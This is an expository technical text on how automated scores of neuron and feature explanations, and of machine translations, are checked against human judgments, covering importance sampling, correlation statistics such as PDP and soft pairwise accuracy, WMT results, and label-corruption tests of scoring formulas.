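People can judge explanations of features that nobody designed. Bills and colleagues had people compare explanations of the same neuron. The participants tended to prefer the one with the higher simulation score, and did so more consistently when the scores were further apart. This is some evidence for the score, but a preference can have other causes. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes a study in which people rated summaries without seeing the source text. Their ratings correlated at 0.926 with ratings of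 how well the summaries covered the source. Apparently the raters mostly liked certain summaries, whatever the source contained. It is an open question whether the same happens with feature explanations, but it would be easy to check by having some raters judge the explanations without any excerpts.

The alternative is to ask people whether a concept appears in an input, rather than whether an explanation is good. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a concept and 15 photos, and asked them to select the photos that contained it. The researchers then computed the correlation between these labels and the recorded activations of a neuron in an image model. Only the labels had to come from people, because the activations could be measured directly.

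The problem is cost. Labeling the whole ImageNet validation set for a single explanation, with three raters per photo, would cost about $600. A small random sample doesn't work either. A typical class appears in one photo out of a thousand, so 90 random photos would contain no example about 91 percent of the time, and the correlation would be undefined. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws the informative photos more often and corrects for this afterwards. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ are the activation and the label for photo $i$, each with its mean subtracted and divided by its standard deviation, the correlation over all $n$ photos and its estimate from a sample $S$ of $m$ photos are

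$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar a_i \bar c_i, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1/n}{q_i}\,\bar a_i \bar c_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of drawing photo $i$. The best choice makes $q_i$ proportional to $|\bar a_i \bar c_i|$. The labels are not available before the study, so SigLIP estimates them. A photo ten times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts a tenth as much. Top-and-random sampling also favors active inputs but does not reweight them to correct for this. With importance sampling, the study needed about one-thirtieth as many labels for the same accuracy.

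Raters also make mistakes. On five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", nine workers labeled each of 300 photos, and 13 percent of their answers disagreed with the ImageNet labels. For a rare concept that error rate is ruinous. Among 1,000 random photos with one true example, a worker who errs at random would wrongly select about 130. The researchers handle this with Bayes' rule. If a concept has a 1 percent chance of being in a photo and two raters both say it is there, the probability becomes

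$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

With a starting estimate of 50 percent from SigLIP, the same two answers would raise the chance to 98 percent. Starting from SigLIP's estimate reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

With these savings, the reference is no longer purely human. The study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two models. The winner, Linear Explanations, itself uses SigLIP's labels to choose concepts. On one of the models, a vision transformer, SigLIP's automated scores put it far ahead of the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, at 0.297 to 0.185. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the published version of the study, uses three raters and 180 photos per explanation. The lead is again large, 0.245 to 0.157, when its human labels start from SigLIP's estimates, but it shrinks to 0.102 against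 0.093 when they start from the same low probability for every photo. Chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.43). Much of the apparent human support for the automated result therefore came from SigLIP, though the lead may still be real, because label noise lowers all the purely human figures.

Fixing this would take many more human labels than most studies collect. In the same paper's validation, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation, so a study with fewer ratings would have been a worse reference than the score it was supposed to check. The comparison used concepts with ImageNet labels, which suit both SigLIP and the raters. Crowd workers may do worse on explanations that need specialist knowledge, and none of this work measured explanations of text features.

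### How 97.3 percent and 0.74 can both be true

For text features, the most direct comparison with people is the user study in *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5-mini matched the annotators on 97.3 percent of answers about single texts. Each feature's score was the share of 15 answers that were right, and the correlation between the model's and the annotators' scores was 0.74.

Most of the texts are easy to judge. One test in the paper uses the explanation "words describing round or circular shapes". Nine of the 15 texts contain nothing of the kind, and five contain "round" or "circular" in an obvious sense. Only one, about the eleventh round of a sports season, takes any thought. A careful person and a careful model will agree on the other 14, however they judge that one. But a feature's score depends on the few hard texts, because almost everyone gets the rest right. The average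 score for most of the SAEs in the paper was around 0.92, or roughly one mistake in 15.

An invented example with 30 features, as in the study, reproduces both figures. Suppose that, going by the human answers, ten features have no mistakes, ten have one and ten have two. The model gives the same answers except for a single text in each of 12 features:

| Mistakes by the human | Features | Mistakes by the model |
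| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | six with 0, four with 1 |
| 1 | 10 | two with 0, six with 1, two with 2 |
| 2 | 10 | two with 1, six with 2, two with 3 |

The two agree on 438 of 450 answers, or 97.3 percent, but the correlation between their scores is 0.74. Each disagreement moves a score by one fifteenth, and the scores span only two fifteenths. If the human's mistakes were 0, 3 and 6 instead, the same 12 disagreements would give a correlation of 0.97.

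Both numbers are correct, but they suit different uses. The match rate suggests that GPT-5-mini could replace a person in answering these questions. The correlation is closer to what someone needs to judge which features have better explanations. The two measures also rank the annotators differently. One annotator matched the model on 97.8 percent of answers with a correlation of 0.74, and another matched it on 97.6 percent with a correlation of 0.86.

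The study also doesn't test the scorer alone, because the annotators wrote their own explanations before making predictions and so weren't applying the same text as GPT-5-mini. A low correlation could come from different explanations or from different readings of them. Jin and colleagues report each annotator's agreement with the model but not with the other annotators. Two people might agree no more closely, so it is hard to say whether 0.74 is low.

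### Expert annotation in translation

Translation researchers have a way to answer that last question. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the two annotation methods behind an annual comparison of metrics. In both, annotators look for specific errors before the translation gets a score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they record the type and severity of each error, and a formula generally takes off one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), they mark errors and their severity but not their type, then rate the whole translation from 0 to 100, guided by the labels "broken" at 0, "flawed" at 33, "good" at 66 and "perfect" at 100.

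For the 14 language pairs with ESA, every translation received a second human judgment. Researchers can score the second set against the first as they would score a metric, which gives automatic metrics a human benchmark. If a metric agrees with the first annotator as well as a second annotator does, researchers can't use the first annotator's judgments to show that the metric needs improving. In 2025 the second set arrived too late for most of the analysis. On single segments, the best metric, YiSi-1, reached an agreement of 0.558 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the human benchmark, researchers can't tell from the main results how much of the remaining gap comes from the metric's errors and how much from disagreement between people.

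A similar benchmark for feature explanations would need two people to apply the same explanation to the same texts. Their job would be simpler than a translation annotator's. Translation annotators have to judge the source and the translation together because no instrument measures what a source sentence means, so their judgment is the only reference. A feature's activations are already recorded, so annotators would only have to label which texts fit the explanation, and the score could be calculated from those labels and the activations. Overall grades, like those Paulo and colleagues collected for 81 explanations, ask people to estimate what the researchers could have calculated from such labels.

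Using exact activations as the reference also changes what a disagreement between readers means. Suppose the explanation is "words for separation in space or time" and two careful readers disagree about whether a text about a garden fence fits. Neither has misjudged the feature, since neither was asked about it. The explanation is vague, and its score depends on who reads it. A scorer that agrees with one reader should not lose points for disagreeing with the other. Exact activations can't determine which texts to include, so a reference built on a poor selection of texts will have the same gaps as the selection.

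### When the reference agrees for the wrong reason

A score can agree with human ratings of a quality that it doesn't measure. Dai and colleagues report that several metrics that compare a summary with a human-written one correlated well with ratings of fluency and factual consistency. But the metrics failed to detect the damage when researchers put every verb into its dictionary form, which ruins the grammar, or replaced every person's name with another name from the source, which ruins the facts. Good systems tend to write summaries that are good in every respect, so a metric that detects any one of these qualities will correlate with ratings of the others.

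As a remedy, Dai and colleagues describe sorting the summaries into groups with similar ratings on one quality, computing the correlation for another quality within each group, and averaging the results. Grouping by fluency, for example, prevents a score that only tracks fluency from appearing to measure consistency.

This result comes from summaries, but similar confounds can arise with feature explanations. A stronger explainer may write explanations that are more accurate and also longer and more polished. Features also differ in how easy they are to explain. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain and score, and people will probably rate its explanation highly. Across a mix of simple and obscure features, scores and ratings could correlate well even if neither could be used to tell a good explanation of a given feature from a slightly worse one. Comparing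 several explanations of the same feature removes the effect of these differences between features.

### Agreement among automated scores

An automated score is easiest to check against another automated score. Jin and colleagues scored five SAE designs with GPT-5-mini and again with GPT-5. Within each design, the correlation between the two judges was between 0.81 and 0.94, and both judges ranked the five designs in the same order, so the choice between these two models matters little. But both models come from OpenAI, and they answered the same kind of question, with scores computed by the same formula. If the test texts don't reveal that an explanation is too broad, both judges will overrate it.

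A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let each judge's score be the sum of the explanation's true faithfulness $T$, an error $E$ that both judges share, and an error of its own, and suppose that these are unrelated to one another. If the judges' own errors have the same variance $\sigma_D^2$, the correlation between the two scores $X$ and $Y$ is

$$r_{XY} = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_D^2}$$

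With $\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_E^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_D^2 = 0.25$, the judges correlate with each other at 0.89, but each correlates with true faithfulness at only 0.67. If $\sigma_T^2$ were 0 and $\sigma_E^2$ were 2, the judges would still correlate at 0.89, but their scores would contain no information about faithfulness. High agreement between judges therefore rules out large separate errors but not a large shared error.

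Related models are likely to share errors. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that language models evaluating text favor their own outputs and those of similar models. That evidence isn't about feature explanations, but many procedures in this field use one model as both explainer and scorer.

Agreement between scoring methods means more when the methods have less in common. The highest correlation between Paulo and colleagues' methods, 0.75 for fuzzing and simulation, is partly by design, because EleutherAI intended fuzzing to approximate simulation more closely than detection does. When two methods rank the same explanations very differently, they can't both be good measures of the same thing, and human labels would be most useful for the explanations they disagree about most. The translation organizers already do something similar by restricting human evaluation to the half of the source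 texts that the systems translated most differently.

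## How agreement between scores and a reference is measured

A claim that a score "correlates with human judgment" at 0.7 is incomplete unless it specifies the level, the grouping and the statistic. The level is whether the comparison uses single explanations or averages over whole SAEs or explainers. The grouping is which explanations are compared with one another. The statistic defines what counts as agreement. Changing any of these can turn a good result into a bad one, even with the same scores and ratings.

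### Three correlations from one set of scores

Suppose three SAEs have four features each, and people have rated every feature's explanation from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented:

| SAE | Scores | Human ratings, in the same order | Average score | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.54, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 | 36, 52, 28, 44 | 0.60 | 40 |
| B | 0.64, 0.68, 0.72, 0.76 | 56, 72, 48, 64 | 0.70 | 60 |
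| C | 0.74, 0.78, 0.82, 0.86 | 76, 92, 68, 84 | 0.80 | 80 |

The average scores rise with the average ratings, and the correlation between the averages is 1. Within each SAE, the correlation between scores and ratings is exactly 0. Pooling all 12 features gives a correlation of 0.77.

A researcher could use this score to find the SAE with the best explanations, but not to find the best-explained features of SAE C, whose top-rated feature (92) has the second-lowest score. A score can also rank features well within an SAE but rank the SAEs wrongly. If something about SAE A's test texts added 0.3 to all its scores, the ranking inside A would stay the same, but A would move from last place to first. The perfect correlation between averages is weak evidence, because a score that ordered three SAEs at random would get them right one time in six.

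The pooled figure is the hardest to interpret. An identity helps:

$$\sum_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)(y_i-y_j) = n\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})$$

Pearson's correlation on the raw values therefore equals Pearson's correlation on the differences between all pairs, if each pair is counted in both directions. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) uses this equivalence to show what a pooled correlation compares. The 12 features form 66 pairs, but only 18 of them compare features from the same SAE. The pooled correlation of 0.77 comes entirely from the other 48 pairs, which compare features from different SAEs. If the SAEs' average scores and average ratings were both twice as far apart, the pooled correlation would rise to 0.93, but the score would be just as useless within each SAE.

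Translation researchers usually group scores by segment instead, comparing different translations of the same segment, because a score of 80 on an easy segment and 70 on a hard one don't show which translator did better. Similarly, comparing several explanations of the same feature works for comparing explainers, but not for comparing SAEs, because different SAEs don't share features.

### Counting pairs

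Pearson's correlation also assumes that ratings rise with scores at a constant slope, and a few extreme values can dominate it. Kendall's correlation avoids both problems by using only the order within each pair. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both columns and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Within each SAE in the example, three pairs agree and three disagree, so $\tau$ is 0. Over all 66 pairs, 53 agree and 13 disagree, and $\tau$ is 0.61. Pairwise accuracy expresses the same count as a percentage. In the form that Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, give, $m$ is the metric's score, $h$ the human score and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of pairs, without those that people rated equal:

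$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{sgn}(m_j-m_i)=\operatorname{sgn}(h_j-h_i)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two signs match and 0 if they don't. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is $(\tau+1)/2$, which in the example is 0.50 within SAEs and 0.80 overall. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used pairwise accuracy to compare metrics at the system level from 2021 to 2023.

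The drawback is that every pair counts equally. If people see almost no difference between two systems, the human order is close to a coin toss, but a metric that has it the other way round loses as much as one that confuses the best system with the worst. Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) in 2024 to fix this:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\left(1-\left|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

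Here $p^{h}_{ij}$ comes from a permutation test on the human scores. The test shuffles the scores between systems $i$ and $j$ many times and records how often chance gives $j$ at least as large a lead as it really has. A value near 0 is strong evidence that $j$ is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence for $i$, and 0.5 means no visible difference. The same test on the metric's scores gives $p^{m}_{ij}$. Three invented pairs show how the two statistics differ:

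| Human $p$ | Metric $p$ | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the first row, neither the human ratings nor the metric's scores show a clear difference between the systems, and SPA counts this as agreement. In the second, the metric puts the systems in the right order but doesn't show how clear the difference is, so SPA counts this as only partial agreement.

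SPA would be easy to apply to explainers that describe the same features, because the test can swap their scores one feature at a time, as it does with segments in translation. To compare two SAEs, the test would have to shuffle whole features between them. Detecting the same difference would then usually take more features, because some features are much easier to explain than others and this variation no longer cancels out.

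### Why ties matter

Scores for single features often tie, though averages over many features rarely do. SAEBench's score is the accuracy on 14 texts, so it has only 15 possible values. If a scorer is right on each text with probability 0.9, independently of the others, two features get the same score 26 percent of the time. With 200 texts, they would tie about 7 percent of the time.

The treatment of these ties can decide which score looks better. Here are four invented explanations of one feature. Score X is the number of correct answers out of 14, and score Y is an AUC:

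| Explanation | Human rating (1–4) | Score X | Score Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 13 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 0.60 |

If the calculation leaves out every tie, X and Y both agree perfectly with the reference. But X's result is based on only three pairs, and X doesn't distinguish explanation 3 from the two better ones. A score could do well on this measure by giving nearly every explanation the same value and separating only the obvious failures.

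Deutsch and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with a version of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for predicting ties correctly:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C+T_{both}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

$T_{both}$ is the number of pairs that tie in both columns. X now gets four of the six pairs right, or 0.67. Y gets five right, or 0.83. It misses only the pair of explanations 1 and 2, which people rated equal but Y scores 0.01 apart. A score with many decimal places almost never ties exactly, so it almost always gets such pairs wrong. Tie calibration therefore treats small differences as ties, up to a threshold chosen to give the metric its best result. With any threshold from 0.01 up to just under 0.07, Y gets all six pairs right, or 1. Tie calibration can't help X, because it can't separate explanations that already have the same score.

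One drawback of calibration is that the threshold depends on the human ratings meant for testing the metric. Shayegh and colleagues cite evidence that calibration is unreliable. The result should also be compared with a baseline. On the English–German data from WMT24, Dilanni and Deutsch report an $\text{acc}_{eq}$ of 0.429 for a metric that gives every translation of a segment the same score, which is how often the human ratings tied. BLEU, an old metric that counts shared word sequences, got 0.431, and the best metric got 0.542.

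### Counting the size of differences

Because $\text{acc}_{eq}$ depends only on order, it treats a trivial preference like a strong one. Pearson's correlation takes size into account, but computing it separately for each segment and averaging the results causes another problem. With few translations per segment, a tiny difference can determine the whole correlation. The same would happen with explanations. Suppose two features have three explanations each:

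| Feature | Human ratings | Scores | Pearson's correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90, 60, 30 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80, 80, 79 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.81 | −0.76 |

The score ranked the explanations correctly where they differed, and failed only where people saw practically no difference between them. The average of the two correlations is 0.12, which misleadingly suggests that the score is almost worthless.

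Dilanni and Deutsch propose pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), which takes differences only within a group and then computes one correlation over the differences from all groups. For explanations $i$ and $j$ of feature $g$, with scores $x$ and ratings $y$, it would be

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_g\sum_{i,j}(x_{gi}-x_{gj})(y_{gi}-y_{gj})}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_{i,j}(x_{gi}-x_{gj})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_{i,j}(y_{gi}-y_{gj})^2}}$$

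PDP is 0.996 for the two features above because the differences for feature 2 are too small to matter. If the groups are the three SAEs from the first example, PDP is 0 because it excludes comparisons between SAEs.

The choice of statistic makes a real difference to which metrics look good. These are some of the ranks among the 26 metrics in the same WMT24 data:

| Metric | Pearson per segment, averaged | Pooled Pearson | $\text{acc}_{eq}$ | PDP |
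| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCOMET | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| BLEURT-20 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| metametrics_qe | 19 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

Nobody knows the true ranking, so the case for PDP depends on how a sensible statistic should behave. On English–German data from 2023, two further rounds of human ratings ranked first and second among all raters under PDP, but fifth and eighth under $\text{acc}_{eq}$. This is one argument for PDP, provided that people are better judges than the metrics.

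Dilanni and Deutsch built a perfect detector for each type of translation error and measured how well each one agreed with the full human scores. Under PDP, the detectors' results had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how heavily annotators penalized each type of error and 0.40 with the number of errors of each type. Under $\text{acc}_{eq}$, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.66. PDP thus favors metrics that catch serious errors, and $\text{acc}_{eq}$ favors metrics that catch frequent ones. PDP is also less affected by random noise, but a single extreme value can distort it badly.

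For features, PDP is the better choice if people will use the scores to discard bad explanations. If they have to choose between explanations that are all fairly good, PDP may hide the failures that matter to them, as it did with feature 2.

### What happened at WMT in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 evaluation task shows how much the level can matter with real metrics. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, using SPA for systems and $\text{acc}_{eq}$ with tie calibration for segments. These are some averages over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations:

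| Rater | How it works | Systems (SPA) | Segments ($\text{acc}_{eq}$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | language model with a simple prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3, with the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | language model with a simple prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of word vectors to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
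| BERTScore | similarity of word vectors to the reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |

Language models were the best raters of translation systems, but the top three for individual segments were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which date from between 2015 and 2020. Claude 4 was among the best raters for choosing a translation system but among the worst for choosing a translation. If feature scores behave similarly, a scorer that ranks SAEs well might still be unreliable for single features. Likewise, Paulo and colleagues' correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human ratings of single explanations doesn't establish that average fuzzing scores rank SAEs correctly.

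The result surprised the organizers, because trained metrics had beaten string-based ones in previous years. They point out that the source texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were as long as paragraphs, each language pair had fewer segments, and the languages and translation quality varied more than before. Any of these changes could have contributed, but they all happened in the same year and the organizers didn't test them separately, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. The organizers did check whether SPA explained why string-based metrics did so well on systems. Replacing it with ordinary pairwise accuracy changed no rater's result by more than 0.033. The main difference was that SPA separated the raters into 20 significantly different ranks, while pairwise accuracy separated them into 10. This check doesn't cover the results on segments, which used a different statistic.

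Access to references explains some of the gap. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore compare a translation with a human reference, while the language models with a simple prompt were given only the source and the translation. At the segment level, TASER scored 0.549 with the reference and 0.499 without it. The metrics that depend most on references also lose the most accuracy when the references are poor. The SPA of YiSi-1 was 0.163 lower on language pairs with weak references than on those with the best ones, and the SPA of chrF was 0.152 lower. The drop for GPT-4.1, which used no references, was only 0.030.

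Ties may be another cause, although the organizers don't list them. A diagnostic metric that uses only the source text, and so ties on every pair, got 0.193 on segments. Human ratings therefore tied on about 19 percent of pairs. A metric that ordered translations at random and never tied would be right on half of the remaining pairs, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 got 0.352 and DeepSeek V3 got 0.368. They can hardly be worse than random at judging translations, since both did well on systems. More likely, they gave many translations identical scores, as language models often do when asked for a number out of 100. If so, part of their poor result comes from coarse scores. Feature scores based on a few yes-or-no answers would also be coarse.

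The results for 2026 are out. The conference took place in Budapest in late October, and the program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organizers' findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces some of the official figures, for eight priority translation directions. WMT now uses PDP for segments, and language models lead at both levels:

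| Rater | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |

Tencent selected these rows to promote its own rater, TransRubric, which scored 0.744 and 0.920. The team writes that all raters built on language models clearly beat conventional metrics, but in its own table gemba-poly, which uses a language model, does worse than chrF at both levels.

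The reversal on segments would make sense if ties had held language models back in 2025, because PDP treats a tie as a difference of zero rather than an outright error. But too much else changed to be sure. The models are newer, and the language pairs are different. According to the WMT (2026) task description, annotators now see three translations at once, and the references are machine translations that people corrected or software selected, instead of human translations written from scratch. The new references probably hurt chrF and BERTScore.

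Even people don't agree closely on single translations. *Hy-MT3* also reports a test in which ten professional annotators each rated three translations of 217 texts. On average, an annotator agreed with the expert-revised ratings on 54.7 percent of pairs, even though the experts had started from the annotators' own scores. TransRubric agreed on 59.9 percent. Agreement near 0.6 on single feature explanations would likewise need to be compared with human agreement.

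### How the pool tilts the result

The measured agreement also depends on which translation systems are compared, even when the level, grouping and statistic are fixed. A translation can fail in adequacy, by not conveying the meaning of the source, or in fluency, by being ungrammatical or unnatural. The overall human score adds up both kinds of error. If the systems differ a lot in adequacy but little in fluency, the human ranking mostly reflects adequacy, and metrics that detect adequacy errors will agree with it best.

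Shayegh and colleagues found this tilt toward adequacy in five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024. The average variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. Ranking systems by adequacy alone reproduced the overall human order for 96 percent of pairs, while ranking them by fluency alone reproduced it for 76 percent. In 26 to 33 percent of pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency, so no metric could match both rankings.

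Part of the tilt towards adequacy reflects a real preference, because annotators may consider adequacy errors more serious. The rest comes from the choice of systems. To reduce that part, the researchers built artificial systems from existing translations. One system consisted of the most adequate translation of every segment, another of the second most adequate, and so on, with a similar series for fluency. In this more balanced pool, the metric CometKiwi 22 XXL, which leans towards adequacy, fell from first to seventh of 13 by pairwise accuracy. A version of MetricX that the researchers had trained rose from seventh to third.

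Artificial systems have drawbacks of their own. In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) show that their scores vary unrealistically little from segment to segment, which also distorts the p-values in SPA. They keep the real systems instead and give them different weights. If $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the weighted variances of adequacy and fluency between systems, the balance of the pool is

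$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

Their algorithm finds the weights closest to equal that produce a chosen $\beta$. They no longer call the imbalance a bias to remove, since nobody knows what mix of systems would be representative. On Chinese–English data from 2023, the ranking of popular metrics changed repeatedly as $\beta$ varied, but on English–German data from 2024 it hardly changed. Controlling $\beta$ doesn't make rankings stable in general, because they also changed when the researchers removed systems at random, and the balance of adequacy and fluency wasn't the main reason for those changes.

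For feature explanations, the closest counterpart is the balance between explanations that are too broad and explanations that are too narrow. Suppose four explainers make these numbers of errors on 200 test texts:

| Explainer | Errors from being too broad | Errors from being too narrow | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Q | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| R | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| S | 40 | 8 | 48 |

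A score that detects only excessive breadth orders all six pairs of explainers correctly, while one that detects only excessive narrowness orders two correctly. When breadth replaces adequacy, $\beta$ is 0.96. Swapping the two columns of errors would swap the two scores' results without making either score better or worse.

This effect was measured in translation, so its size for features is unknown, but some of the conditions for it exist. Explainers that see only the strongest-activating texts can write explanations as narrow as the one that left out *Buffy*, so a pool that mixes them with explainers that see the full range of activations may differ mainly in narrowness. Plain accuracy on mostly inactive texts penalizes narrow explanations only lightly, so it would agree poorly with the reference in that pool and much better in one where the main fault was vagueness. Researchers who have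 labels for which texts fit an explanation can compare them with the recorded activations, count the two kinds of error separately for each explainer, and report the balance next to the agreement figure.

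## Testing scoring formulas with deliberately wrong labels

A scoring formula can favor broad or narrow explanations regardless of which features and explainers are compared. Researchers can check for this without human ratings by taking an explanation they know to be right, deliberately corrupting its labels, and seeing whether the score drops. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 formulas this way, and most of the commonly used ones failed.

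### A neuron for pets

Their starting point is an imaginary neuron and six photos: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. For a given explanation, let $TP$ be the number of photos that fit it and activate the neuron, $FP$ the number that fit it but don't activate the neuron, and $FN$ the number that activate the neuron but don't fit. Then

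$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union: the photos that are in both groups, divided by the photos that are in at least one.

| Explanation | TP | FP | FN | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
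| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for "pet" and "animal", so it doesn't penalize an explanation that is too broad. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it doesn't penalize one that is too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" above all the other explanations. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would rank them the same way as IoU, because it equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, which increases with IoU.

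### The two tests

The tests apply the same idea to large datasets. If an explanation fits $m$ of $n$ inputs, its label is 1 on those $m$ inputs and 0 on the rest.

- The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half. The result resembles an explanation that is too narrow.
- The Extra Labels Test changes each 0 to 1 with probability $m/(n-m)$, which on average doubles the number of 1s. The result resembles an explanation that is too broad.

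An ImageNet class applies to 50 of the 50,000 validation photos, so it ends up with about 25 labels in one test and about 100 in the other.

Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every formula to run from 0 to 1, then counted the neurons whose scores fell by more than 0.001 with the spoiled labels. A formula passes if this happens for over 90 percent of real neurons and over 90 percent of idealized ones on both tests.

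The real neurons came from eight settings. Four used both output and hidden neurons from image classifiers for ImageNet and for photos of places. Two used units trained to detect attributes of birds, and two used the output neurons of GPT-2 for the 500 most common tokens. None used SAE features. The idealized neurons had an activation of 1 wherever the explanation fit and 0 everywhere else. They differed only in how often they were active, from about half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

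### Which formulas pass

These are the shares of real neurons whose score fell, averaged over the eight settings:

| Formula | Missing Labels Test | Extra Labels Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
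| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

The first five formulas pass. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC often miss explanations that are too broad, while precision, inverse AUC and the mean activation difference often miss those that are too narrow. Accuracy and Spearman correlation fail both tests.

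A rate near 50 percent usually means the score moved up or down by chance. For example, deleting labels at random removes about the same proportion of correct and incorrect labels, so it doesn't systematically lower precision. On the idealized neurons, where every label starts out correct, precision stays at 1 and the rate is 0.

The averages make F1, IoU and AUPRC look a little more reliable than they are. On the output neurons of the places classifier, missing labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 56.8 percent of neurons and AUPRC for 84.4 percent. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the pass rule on their project page as 90 percent "in each setting", and only Pearson correlation and cosine similarity meet that standard.

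The problem with F1 may come from its threshold, the activation level above which a neuron counts as active. If the threshold is very high, the neuron counts as active on far fewer photos than fit the explanation. F1 then behaves much like precision, so halving the labels lowers it only slightly.

### Why rare features cause the failures

Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, with activation 1 on those and 0 elsewhere. Here are the scores for a perfect explanation, one that covers the right 10 inputs plus 10 others, and one that covers only 5 of the right 10:

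| Inputs covered | Accuracy | AUC | Mean activation difference | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the right 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the right 10 and 10 others | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 of the right 10 | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 0.67 |

The broad explanation is wrong about half the inputs it covers, but its AUC is almost perfect. AUC compares active inputs with inactive ones, and only 10 of the 9,990 inactive inputs are mistakes. Accuracy has the same problem because it counts all 9,980 inputs that the explanation correctly leaves out. F1 doesn't count those inputs, so it falls by a third.

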